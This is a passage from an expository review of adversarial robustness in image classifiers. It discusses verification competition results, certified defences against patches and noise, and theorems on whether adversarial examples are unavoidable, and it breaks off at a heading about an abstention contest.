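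The regular track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming agent Claude Code.

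The 94% is not a success rate for image recognition in general, because many of the problems have only a handful of inputs, such as the five numbers that describe two aircraft on a possible collision course. One group of problems tested CIFAR-10 classifiers built as transformers, a design common in modern AI, but these had at most 76,000 adjustable numbers, and the permitted change was only 1/255 per value. VGG-16, a full-sized photograph classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, accounted for just 18 problems, and some of those allowed a change to only one pixel. Another 45 problems used compact road-sign networks in which most weights are either 1 or −1. But the people who proposed some of the image problems had removed the easy ones, so the figure isn't simply inflated.

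Certified accuracy is more informative. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a method that keeps the bounds tight, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
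| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, less than half of the 73.71% that the record adversarially trained model reached under attack. The gap exists mostly because the certified network is weak. α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the pictures undecided for the standard network at 8/255, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%, and a faster verifier would add little. Training the network to be easy to verify had already reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 57%. Engineers currently have to choose between higher accuracy under known attacks and proofs that cover fewer pictures.

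At 2/255, the verifier's speed matters more. The wide network's true figure could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%, and Kaulen argues that slow verification is becoming a serious obstacle to progress.

Mangal and colleagues are optimistic that training can reduce the computation needed for proof. They favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the top class leads by 2 and that lead can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. This check is almost instant. They cite a result by Leino that, whenever pictures of different classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify in this way. The result doesn't show that training can find such a function, and the figures above suggest that finding one is hard.

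### Graffiti as a patch with any content

Graffiti falls outside the usual norm balls, but a proof can cover a different set of inputs. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) let the attacker paint anything inside a small square placed anywhere in the picture. A 5-by-5-pixel patch has 75 colour values, which allows about 10^180 patterns in each position.

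The classifier processes a picture one narrow band at a time. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, it blanks out everything except a vertical band of 4 columns, and a network predicts the class from that band. It repeats this for all 32 starting columns, wrapping around at the edge, and chooses the class with the most votes.

A patch 5 columns wide overlaps at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of these bands. The other 24 bands contain the same pixels as before, so their votes can't change. At worst, all 8 affected bands switch from the leading class to the runner-up, and each switch reduces the lead by 2. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore guarantees that no patch of this width can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. If each band casts one vote and the result is 25 to 7, the lead of 18 is enough to complete the proof. The proof takes only 32 runs of the network and requires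 no knowledge of how the network works.

The required lead grows with the patch. A patch 10 columns wide can affect 13 bands, so the lead must be more than 26 votes. If all the other votes go to one rival, the leading class needs 30 of the 32. At 14 columns, the lead must be more than 34 votes, which is impossible with 32 bands. A name sprayed across the lower half of a stop sign is too large for this proof, whether the bands run vertically or horizontally.

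On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.58% of test pictures against any 5 by 5 pixel patch, and their classifier got 83.82% of unaltered pictures right. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, they certified 13.9%, with 44.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ordinary accuracy falls because the proof requires the classifier to recognise objects from narrow strips of the picture, which is hard. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond patches. When Levine and Feizi made small changes to every pixel, their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

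Later defences cover the patch. One of them, PatchCleanser, moves a square mask across a set of positions chosen so that at least one completely hides any permitted patch. It classifies the picture with the mask in each position and, when the answers disagree, adds a second mask to check each dissenting answer. If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, the final answer will still be right after someone adds a permitted patch. The mask that hides the patch gives the right answer wherever the second mask goes, and a wrong answer under any other mask is rejected because it changes when the second mask hides the patch.

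Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that road signs are difficult for this method. They used 2,000 pictures of German signs and allowed one square patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With an ordinary network, PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of the signs. A mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed limit sign, and without them a 30 sign looks the same as an 80. With one of their two networks, PatchCleanser could not certify any of the 651 speed limit signs.

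The team then trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra examples of masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0% for their better network, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The task is close to the stop-sign problem, and this large improvement shows that training and proof can work together. However, the patches were digital, and four signs in ten still had no certificate.

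Results on other pictures are better. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5% robust accuracy against patches covering 2% of the picture, compared with 64.9% for the best earlier defence of its type. Its reported accuracy on clean pictures is 84.5%.

All these guarantees assume a limit on the size and number of patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that real artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places at once. Real graffiti often does all three. Two small stickers at opposite edges of a sign are well under the limit on area but break the assumption of a single patch. A proof for two patches is possible in principle, but it has to allow for many more combinations of masks or many more lost votes, which makes certificates harder to get.

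### Noise and the size of the guarantee

For slight changes spread over a whole photograph, the best-known proof again treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of the picture, add fresh random noise to each one, classify them all and report the most common answer. They proved that this answer can't change if the picture moves by a Euclidean distance of less than

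R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common label and the second most common label are pA and pB, respectively. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and the remaining 1% all goes to one rival class, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture. In the worst case, the border between the two classes is flat, with 99% of the cloud on one side, so it lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. An attacker who moves the picture moves the whole cloud with it. The top class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the border, which takes a move of 2.33 × 0.5,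 or about 1.16.

The certified radius of 1.16 is a very short distance for a photograph. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Adding mild random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the picture by about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, which is more than thirty times the certified radius. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over all the values, each one moves by less than a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The same change applied to a single colour value is enough to move it from its minimum to its maximum.

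The theorem guarantees that no change shorter than 1.16 alters the answer, even one designed to do so. It does not cover any particular picture with mild noise. The classifier will probably still get most such pictures right, because it already works with much noisier copies, but this has not been proven. A guarantee for every change up to length 39 would also have to cover the few that turn one photograph into something very close to another.

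Increasing σ doesn't solve the problem. To certify a distance of 39 with pA still at 0.99, σ would have to be nearly 17. The whole range from black to white is only 1, so noise that strong would leave nothing of the picture. Getting more noisy copies to agree doesn't help much either. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the radius for σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence.

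Proving a guarantee for a larger ball requires more information about the network than these votes provide. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any change longer than the ball's radius, some network with exactly the same vote probabilities gives a different smoothed answer on the changed input.

The method's great advantage is that it works with networks of any size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The heavier noise needed for the largest radius reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

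Smoothing also does little for pure static, because a certificate would only prove that nearby static gets the same meaningless label. For such inputs, the useful guarantee is that the network's confidence in every class stays below a limit, which researchers have proved for some networks.

### Rotation, brightness, blur and weather

Brightening a picture changes every pixel, but a single number describes the change. A verifier can keep the picture fixed and treat the amount of brightening as the network's only input. A gradual fade from a sharp picture to a blurred copy also needs only one number. Splitting the brightness and blur ranges into smaller pieces is practical, because cutting each into 100 pieces gives only 10,000 combinations. Families like these may be easier to cover by proof than a norm ball in which all 3,072 pixel values vary independently.

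Rotation is harder to verify because a pixel's value can jump up and down as edges in the image pass over it. Mangal and colleagues cite research that sets limits on the angle and then works out how the pixels can change. Such a proof would also cover the positions between the grid points that Engstrom and colleagues searched.

The 2026 competition shows how small the provable movements can be. In one group of problems, based on a collection of indoor scenes, the verifier had to check whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly forwards or turns. The problem setters recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement, and the verifier had to cover every combination of values in those ranges. Most of those combinations are pictures no camera would take. The example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, far less than the vibration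 of a moving car.

Weather has no simple formula, but a proof can use a learned description, like the one Wong and Kolter trained to produce fog. In another group of problems, one network slants a handwritten digit according to a short code, and a second network classifies the result. The verifier treats the two as one long network and tries to prove that the classification is correct for every code within a given distance. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers every picture the first network can draw from those codes. It doesn't establish that a learned description includes all the fog or snow a car will meet.

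### From the description to the road

The main objection to verification is that a proof about pixels is only as good as its description of how those pixels can change. People recognise a stop sign under ivy, spray paint or evening glare, but nobody has written a formula for all the pictures in which they would. Mangal and colleagues agree that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A second neural network could judge whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.

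They answer that norm balls set a minimum standard. If a model changes its answer after an alteration that people can't see, it isn't fit for a safety-critical job. They add that methods first developed for norm balls have made proofs about rotations possible. This is a good reason to continue the research, and a failed proof with a concrete counterexample is a good reason to reject a model. But meeting the minimum standard gives little assurance about graffiti, because a model can meet it and still misread a sign with a sticker on it.

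Mangal and colleagues proved that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the ball, assuming that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid pictures for which this assumption fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For such pictures, a certificate proves that the model still gives a label that people no longer would.

The other half of the objection is that each certificate applies only to inputs close to one picture. Saxena and colleagues certified 60% of 2,000 test signs, but a car will drive past signs outside that set. Statistics can partly answer this. If the test pictures are a random sample of what the camera will see, the certified share on 2,000 pictures is within about three percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. That assumption is weakest for unusual inputs, since a sample taken in summer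 gives little evidence about certified accuracy in snow.

Mangal and colleagues also suggest computing a new certificate for every picture that arrives, and having the model decline to answer when it can't get one. This way, the check is always done on the picture the model is given. The method has to be fast, so it can't spend 1,000 seconds on a sign. The picture may also already contain an attack, which *MRCert* (2026) addresses for patches.

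In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that people read far too much into these certificates. They say a certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get a certificate for every picture. Attacked pictures can have certificates too, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

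This is compatible with the proof by Mangal and colleagues that a picture with a certificate can't be a successful attack, although the two claims seem to conflict. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.5. If an attacker moved the original by 0.4, the original lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer and the attack achieved nothing. If the attacker moved it by 2, the certified answer may be wrong. The guarantee depends on the attacker respecting the limit, and we can't tell from the picture whether they did.

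Proofs can also fail to match the software. A verifier usually models exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a valid proof about the exact network need not hold for the network that actually runs, and they built networks for which every verifier they tested gave wrong results. The verifier may also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes flaws in an existing certifier that could make it approve inputs that were not robust.

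These technical problems look fixable. The solution in the second case was to write a certifier and prove it correct. Szász and colleagues suggest arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal places, whose rounding error has a known limit. The organisers of VNN-COMP want verifiers to eventually output their proofs.

Cullen and colleagues worry most about "security theater", in which a customer skips other precautions because of the word "guarantee". They concede that a certificate can improve a system's security without making it safe. The risk of misleading customers depends largely on how a developer words the claim. Calling the best road-sign model above "certified against stickers" would be misleading. It would be accurate to say that, for 60% of the test signs, no single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the picture can change the model's answer. This claim is narrow, but it holds for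 every design that could fit in the square, which no amount of testing could have established.

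## The case that covering all noise is out of reach

Adversarial training and certificates both start from a picture with a known right answer and work outwards from it. Pure noise has no such starting point, and there are vastly more noise images than images of any other kind. The pessimistic case rests on this counting argument and on theorems that apply to every possible classifier.

### Counting the images

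Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^3,072, or about 10^7,398, possible images of that size. Almost all of them look like static. A classifier with ten classes and no option to abstain has to assign every one of these images to a class, so at least one class contains 10^7,397 or more of them.

The norm ball of 8 steps around a single cat picture holds about 10^3,780 images. Covering the whole image space would still take at least 10^3,618 balls of this size, each with its own certificate, so it is not feasible to cover noise one ball at a time.

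Describing the set of images that a proof should cover is a bigger obstacle than the set's size, which doesn't rule out a proof by itself. The set of all possible images is easy to describe, but it includes pictures of real cats, on which the model should be confident. An engineer wants the proof to cover every image in which people see none of the model's classes, and nobody has a formula for that set.

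The counting argument also shows that every image gets a label, but not that the network assigns it with high confidence. Only experiments can show how confident real networks are on static.

### Where a network is confident

The most direct evidence comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). For each class, the paper studies the set of all images that a network puts in that class with more than 90% confidence.

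Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled it. Their program fills an image with uniform random noise and calculates how to change each value to raise the network's confidence in, say, "cat". It takes a step in that direction, resets any value outside the range 0 to 1, and repeats until the confidence passes 90%. Each new random start gives a new sample.

They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their first measure, the participation ratio, is

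(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen to fit the samples. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is (3λ)²/3λ², or 3. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions, it is 3,072.

The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, a share μ^−d of the samples have a second distance more than μ times the first. On a flat surface, half the samples have a second neighbour more than 1.41 times as far away as the first; in 20 dimensions, half have one more than 1.035 times as far away. The number of samples needed to estimate the dimension reliably grows exponentially with the dimension, so for networks this measure gives only a lower limit.

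The table shows the participation ratios.

| Model | Colour values per image | Images the model matches confidently | Natural images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, with ordinary descriptions | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
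| CLIP, with a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | none exist |

The neighbour measure gave at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. For the ImageNet networks, the team lowered the confidence threshold to 80%.

CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it has no fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6. An ordinary photograph scores only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" and for the random letters both looked like noise. The two sets had about the same dimension, so the variety of real bedrooms can't explain the size of the bedroom set.

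Strictly speaking, the set of images that a network labels with over 90% confidence has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the robust ones. Confidence changes continuously with the input, so an image above 90% can move slightly in any direction and stay above 90%. The participation ratio measures how widely the sampled images spread, and much of that spread comes from the random noise where the search begins. A ratio near 3,072 suggests that the search barely had to change the noise. It doesn't measure what share of unselected noise the network would label with 90% confidence, and that share could be tiny.

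How easily an attacker can find static that fools a network matters more than how common such static is. Nguyen and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that didn't use gradients, and for most of AlexNet's classes it found no static that the network classified with high confidence. That failure now looks more like a limit of the search than a strength of the network.

### From dimension to distance

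Salvatore and colleagues think the same spread explains adversarial examples. If the images a network confidently calls "cat" reach into nearly every part of the space, then every picture of a dog has some of them close by. They worked out the expected distance for a simplified case in which the confident set is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in a space with D dimensions:

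expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the average squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid's centre is 1/6, and no point of the ellipsoid is any closer. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid has some width, and R is the root mean square of its radii. The second term is therefore the square of the distance by which the image overshoots the ellipsoid's edge.

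For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. If d is 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which is close to 512, the average squared distance between two random images. If d is 3,060, the first term is only 2. The second term keeps the total from getting close to zero, and Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 50 for ellipsoids that extend in every direction.

The distance drops sharply, from about 23 to about 7, but the standard CIFAR-10 attack at 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3. The ellipsoid model shows why dimension should matter, but it would not by itself predict that attacks of the usual size succeed.

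Real networks follow the same trend. The team tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one with 0% robust accuracy to the record model of Bartoldson and colleagues. More robust networks tended to have confident sets of lower dimension, and the search had to move farther from random noise to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension and fell towards zero for those with the highest. The distance was usually slightly shorter when the search started from photographs of other classes, but the networks ranked in much the same order. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

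The fixed 90% confidence threshold may explain part of the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident about the real photographs they classify correctly, so 90% is unusually strict for them. On the record model, the search could not be completed for the class "horse". With a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence, the search might find larger sets in the robust networks.

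### What an error rate in noise implies

Slightly noisy photographs, which still have a right answer, lead to a similar conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close the nearest error must be to a picture, given how often a model misreads randomly noisy copies of it.

Suppose that the errors fill a half-space, which means everything on the far side of a flat border. Someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each colour value, and a share μ of the noisy copies lands on the wrong side. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

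distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the randomized smoothing formula, which uses the same geometry. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.23 evenly over the picture, each color value moves by about one step out of 255, which nobody would see.

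The error rate has to fall very steeply to push errors farther from a picture. A distance of 0.5 requires Φ⁻¹(μ) to be −5, an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need the network to classify about ten million noisy copies of one picture without a mistake. Training on noise has fallen far short of that rate. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures with σ up to 0.15, it got 99.9% of the training pictures right at that noise level but only 77.5% of new ones.

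Real networks don't have flat borders, but the formula still works surprisingly well. Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate on each picture, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for most pictures. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246 from the original picture, and the search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was at a distance of 31.4.

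The fit was worse for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the errors of such a network were farther from clean pictures than the formula predicts. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network more resistant to small designed changes but no better at handling noise. The half-space therefore describes many networks well, but not all of them.

Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that, among all error regions containing a given share μ of the noisy copies, a half-space is the farthest from the remaining copies. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the model's error region. A training method can push errors far from most noisy copies only by making errors in noise extremely rare.

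Random testing can easily miss a network's vulnerability to attacks. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) reports on networks that each distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. Attacks succeeded on about 90% of the test pictures that a typical network had classified correctly. But 2,000 random changes per picture, each up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack, caused an error on only 0.17% of the vulnerable pictures. For traffic signs, attacks succeeded on 77%, and random changes caused an error on 0.36% of those.

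### Theorems about every classifier

In 2018, three groups proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Their theorems apply to every classifier, regardless of its design or training.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats each image as a point in a cube with one dimension per colour value and sides from 0 to 1. For a class such as "cat", the proof assumes that cat images are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if spread evenly through the cube, and that the classifier labels no more than half the cube "cat".

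1. The images that the classifier doesn't label "cat" fill at least half the cube.
2. Add every image within a distance ε of that region. A geometric result called an isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the enlarged region leaves out at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.
3. A cat picture is safe only if it lies in the part left out. Since cat pictures are at most U times as dense as an even spread, at most U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of them are safe.

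With U = 1 and ε = 1, the last expression is 0.043/6.28, or about 0.007. So at least 99.3% of the pictures are either already misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image with another label. For CIFAR-10, the cube's diagonal is about 55, so a distance of 1 is very short.

The assumption of an even spread is exactly true of uniform static, though it fits cat pictures poorly. The inequality behind step 2 also works for small regions, so it applies even if a network labels very little static confidently. If a network gives a confident label to only one static image in a million, half of all static images must still lie within 1.9 of such an image, which is about 9 steps out of 255 per value. For half of all static images to be at least 5 away from any confidently labeled one, the share of static with confident labels would have to be below one in 10^35, which is too small for any random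 sample to confirm.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) instead assumes that the inputs are "concentrated", meaning that any region with at least half of the inputs has nearly all the others close by. It also assumes that the classifier makes some errors to begin with. If these errors are common enough, enlarging the error region by a certain distance makes it cover more than half of the inputs. Enlarging it again makes it cover almost all of them.

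Their proof works for any unwanted event, including a confident label on static. If images have 3,072 colour values, all drawn independently, and 1% of the images get confident labels, a bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that an attacker could turn 99% of them into confidently labelled ones by changing at most 169 values in each. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such changes in polynomial time when the initial error rate isn't negligible, which means that the work grows only moderately with the size of the input.

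The third theorem is about photographs. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces every picture from d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. Smooth means that a small change to these numbers changes the picture by at most L times as much. If no class accounts for more than half of the pictures, the share within a distance η of a different label is at least

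1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this comes to about 83%. Fawzi and colleagues use a scale on which a typical picture has a length of about √d. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of 2% of the picture's length would therefore fool any classifier on most pictures. With d = 20, the figure is about 45%, which is not a small change.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, a standard design for image models, when their weights are random. Since these networks haven't been trained, bad training can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

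### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorems are sound, but they don't rule out a network that keeps every confidence low on all static. Shafahi and colleagues count any change of label, whatever the confidence. On static, a switch from "cat" at 11% to "truck" at 11% does no harm, because nobody should act on either answer. The calculation with one image in a million doesn't rule out such a network either, since the share of confident labels could be zero. Shafahi and colleagues also note that a classifier with a "don't know" answer could escape their bounds.

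Finding such a network may be the harder problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are enough to identify it, but no algorithm of a broad standard type can find it efficiently. Researchers constructed these problems to show that this can happen, and it isn't known whether image recognition has the same difficulty.

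The best evidence is that Shafahi and colleagues' assumption fails badly for photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the cube a class of pictures occupies. They drew the smallest box around all the pictures in a class that was aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary most. For photographs of 30 kinds of food at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about 10^−1,094 of the cube's volume.

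U must then be at least 10^1,094. With a U that large, the guarantee is empty until ε reaches about 28, and two random images are only about 23 apart. The exact volumes are rough, because the team had to add dozens of flipped, rotated and filtered copies of each photograph to get enough data. But an error of several hundred orders of magnitude wouldn't rescue the theorem. (The team also corrected the exponent in the published version, and the formula above includes the correction.)

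Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class fits into an exponentially small part of the input space. That condition isn't enough by itself, but if the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Nobody knows how to check whether classes of real photographs are far enough apart.

In practice, attacks still get easier as pictures get larger. The same team trained networks on identical photographs at four sizes. For an adversarially trained network that sorts vegetable seeds, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time had to change each value by an average of about 6.6 steps at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 1.2 steps at 400 by 400. The total Euclidean distance was almost the same, at about 2.9 and 3.2, as the half-space formula would suggest, since it doesn't include the number of pixels.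 A change of a fixed total distance is harder to see when an attacker spreads it over more pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues had already argued that image size alone can't be the cause. Enlarging a handwritten digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best possible classifier exactly as robust, as long as the permitted change grows in proportion. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have nearly as many values. Attacks worked far better on the CIFAR-10 networks, even after adversarial training. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

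Human vision is the most familiar counterexample, because a theorem about every classifier also applies to people, and they cope with small changes far better than networks do, as Bartoldson and colleagues showed with human raters. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if only large changes fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues' estimate that natural images have 10 to 20 dimensions supports this conclusion.

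Existing networks are also far below the theoretical limit on robustness. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that for CIFAR-10, a change of 10% of a picture's vector length must be enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures. For an adversarially trained network, 0.2% was enough. Even if the limit is real, robustness could improve fiftyfold before reaching it. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a similar answer to whether this kind of geometry explains the adversarial examples seen in practice: "likely not by itself".

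### Cause and correlation

The theorems don't explain why today's networks are so far below the theoretical limit on robustness. Salvatore and colleagues attribute the gap to the dimension of the confident sets, but their evidence is a correlation. None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce that dimension. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, or greater robustness might cause the lower dimension.

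Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different cause, superposition, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons and interfere with one another. The interference is usually small because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly so that the interference adds up, much as tiny pixel changes add up in a linear classifier.

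To test this, they built small networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appears. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody knows how to control superposition in real networks, so in ResNet18, a full-sized image network, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

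This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it comes from toy models. Both explanations could be right, since interference between features might be why almost any noise can reach a confident label. To test Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis directly, researchers could train networks to have low-dimensional confident sets, without adversarial training, and then attack them.

The best reason for optimism comes from their own samples. For a CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy, the search from random noise sometimes ended in an image that people can recognise as a deer, a dog or a horse. These classes had the lowest participation ratios in that network, between 80 and 140. When the network confidently labels such an image "deer", it is right, because the search has turned the noise into a picture of a deer.

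Most of the network's other classes still produced images that look like noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy, meaning that it withstood standard attacks on 43% of real photographs, produced nothing recognisable in any class. So robustness around photographs can improve a lot before behaviour on noise visibly improves. No network tested so far has reached the 10 or so dimensions of natural images, but the best ones have come down from about 3,060 to about 250 without anyone training them for it.

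## The case for letting the model decline to answer

The theorems about unavoidable errors assume that a classifier assigns every image to a class, so they may not apply to one that can abstain, or decline to answer. Supporters of abstention think the goal should be a model that is never confidently wrong about a battered stop sign, rather than one that reads every such sign correctly. The same goal suits meaningless inputs such as static, because abstaining is the right response to them.

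In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) called for models that never make confident mistakes. A model makes a confident mistake when it gives a wrong answer to an unambiguous picture although it could have abstained. They accepted that models may reach this goal only on tasks with clear right answers, and they designed a contest around a very easy task.

### Birds, bicycles and a 90-day prize

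In the contest, a defender submits a model with three possible outputs: "bird", "bicycle" and "abstain". Attackers get the model's code and trained weights and may submit any picture, including photographs, computer renderings and the output of image generators. At least three people judge each picture. If they all agree that it clearly shows a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence is broken. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money, and the other half goes to successful attackers.

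A model that abstained on everything would be unbeatable, so defenders also had to pass a test on a private set of clean pictures. The proposal gives the pass mark as 80% accuracy in one place and as perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures in another. A model that gets 80 of 100 clean pictures right and 20 wrong meets only the first standard. The second fits the goal better because it lets the model abstain on the hardest fifth of the pictures but not make mistakes.

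The contest's judging rules exclude most noise and probably much graffiti. Brown and Olsson (2018) explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that the organisers would discard ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and pictures with no obvious answer, such as random noise. A model could therefore call all static a bird at 99% confidence and still win. Judges also had to confirm that nothing covered any part of the object, which would probably rule out a bicycle with a sticker across its frame.

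The organisers wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so if every defence had still failed, that would have been strong evidence against the whole approach. A winning defence would have shown only that a model can handle clear, unobstructed images of birds and bicycles.

### The warm-up and the missing contest

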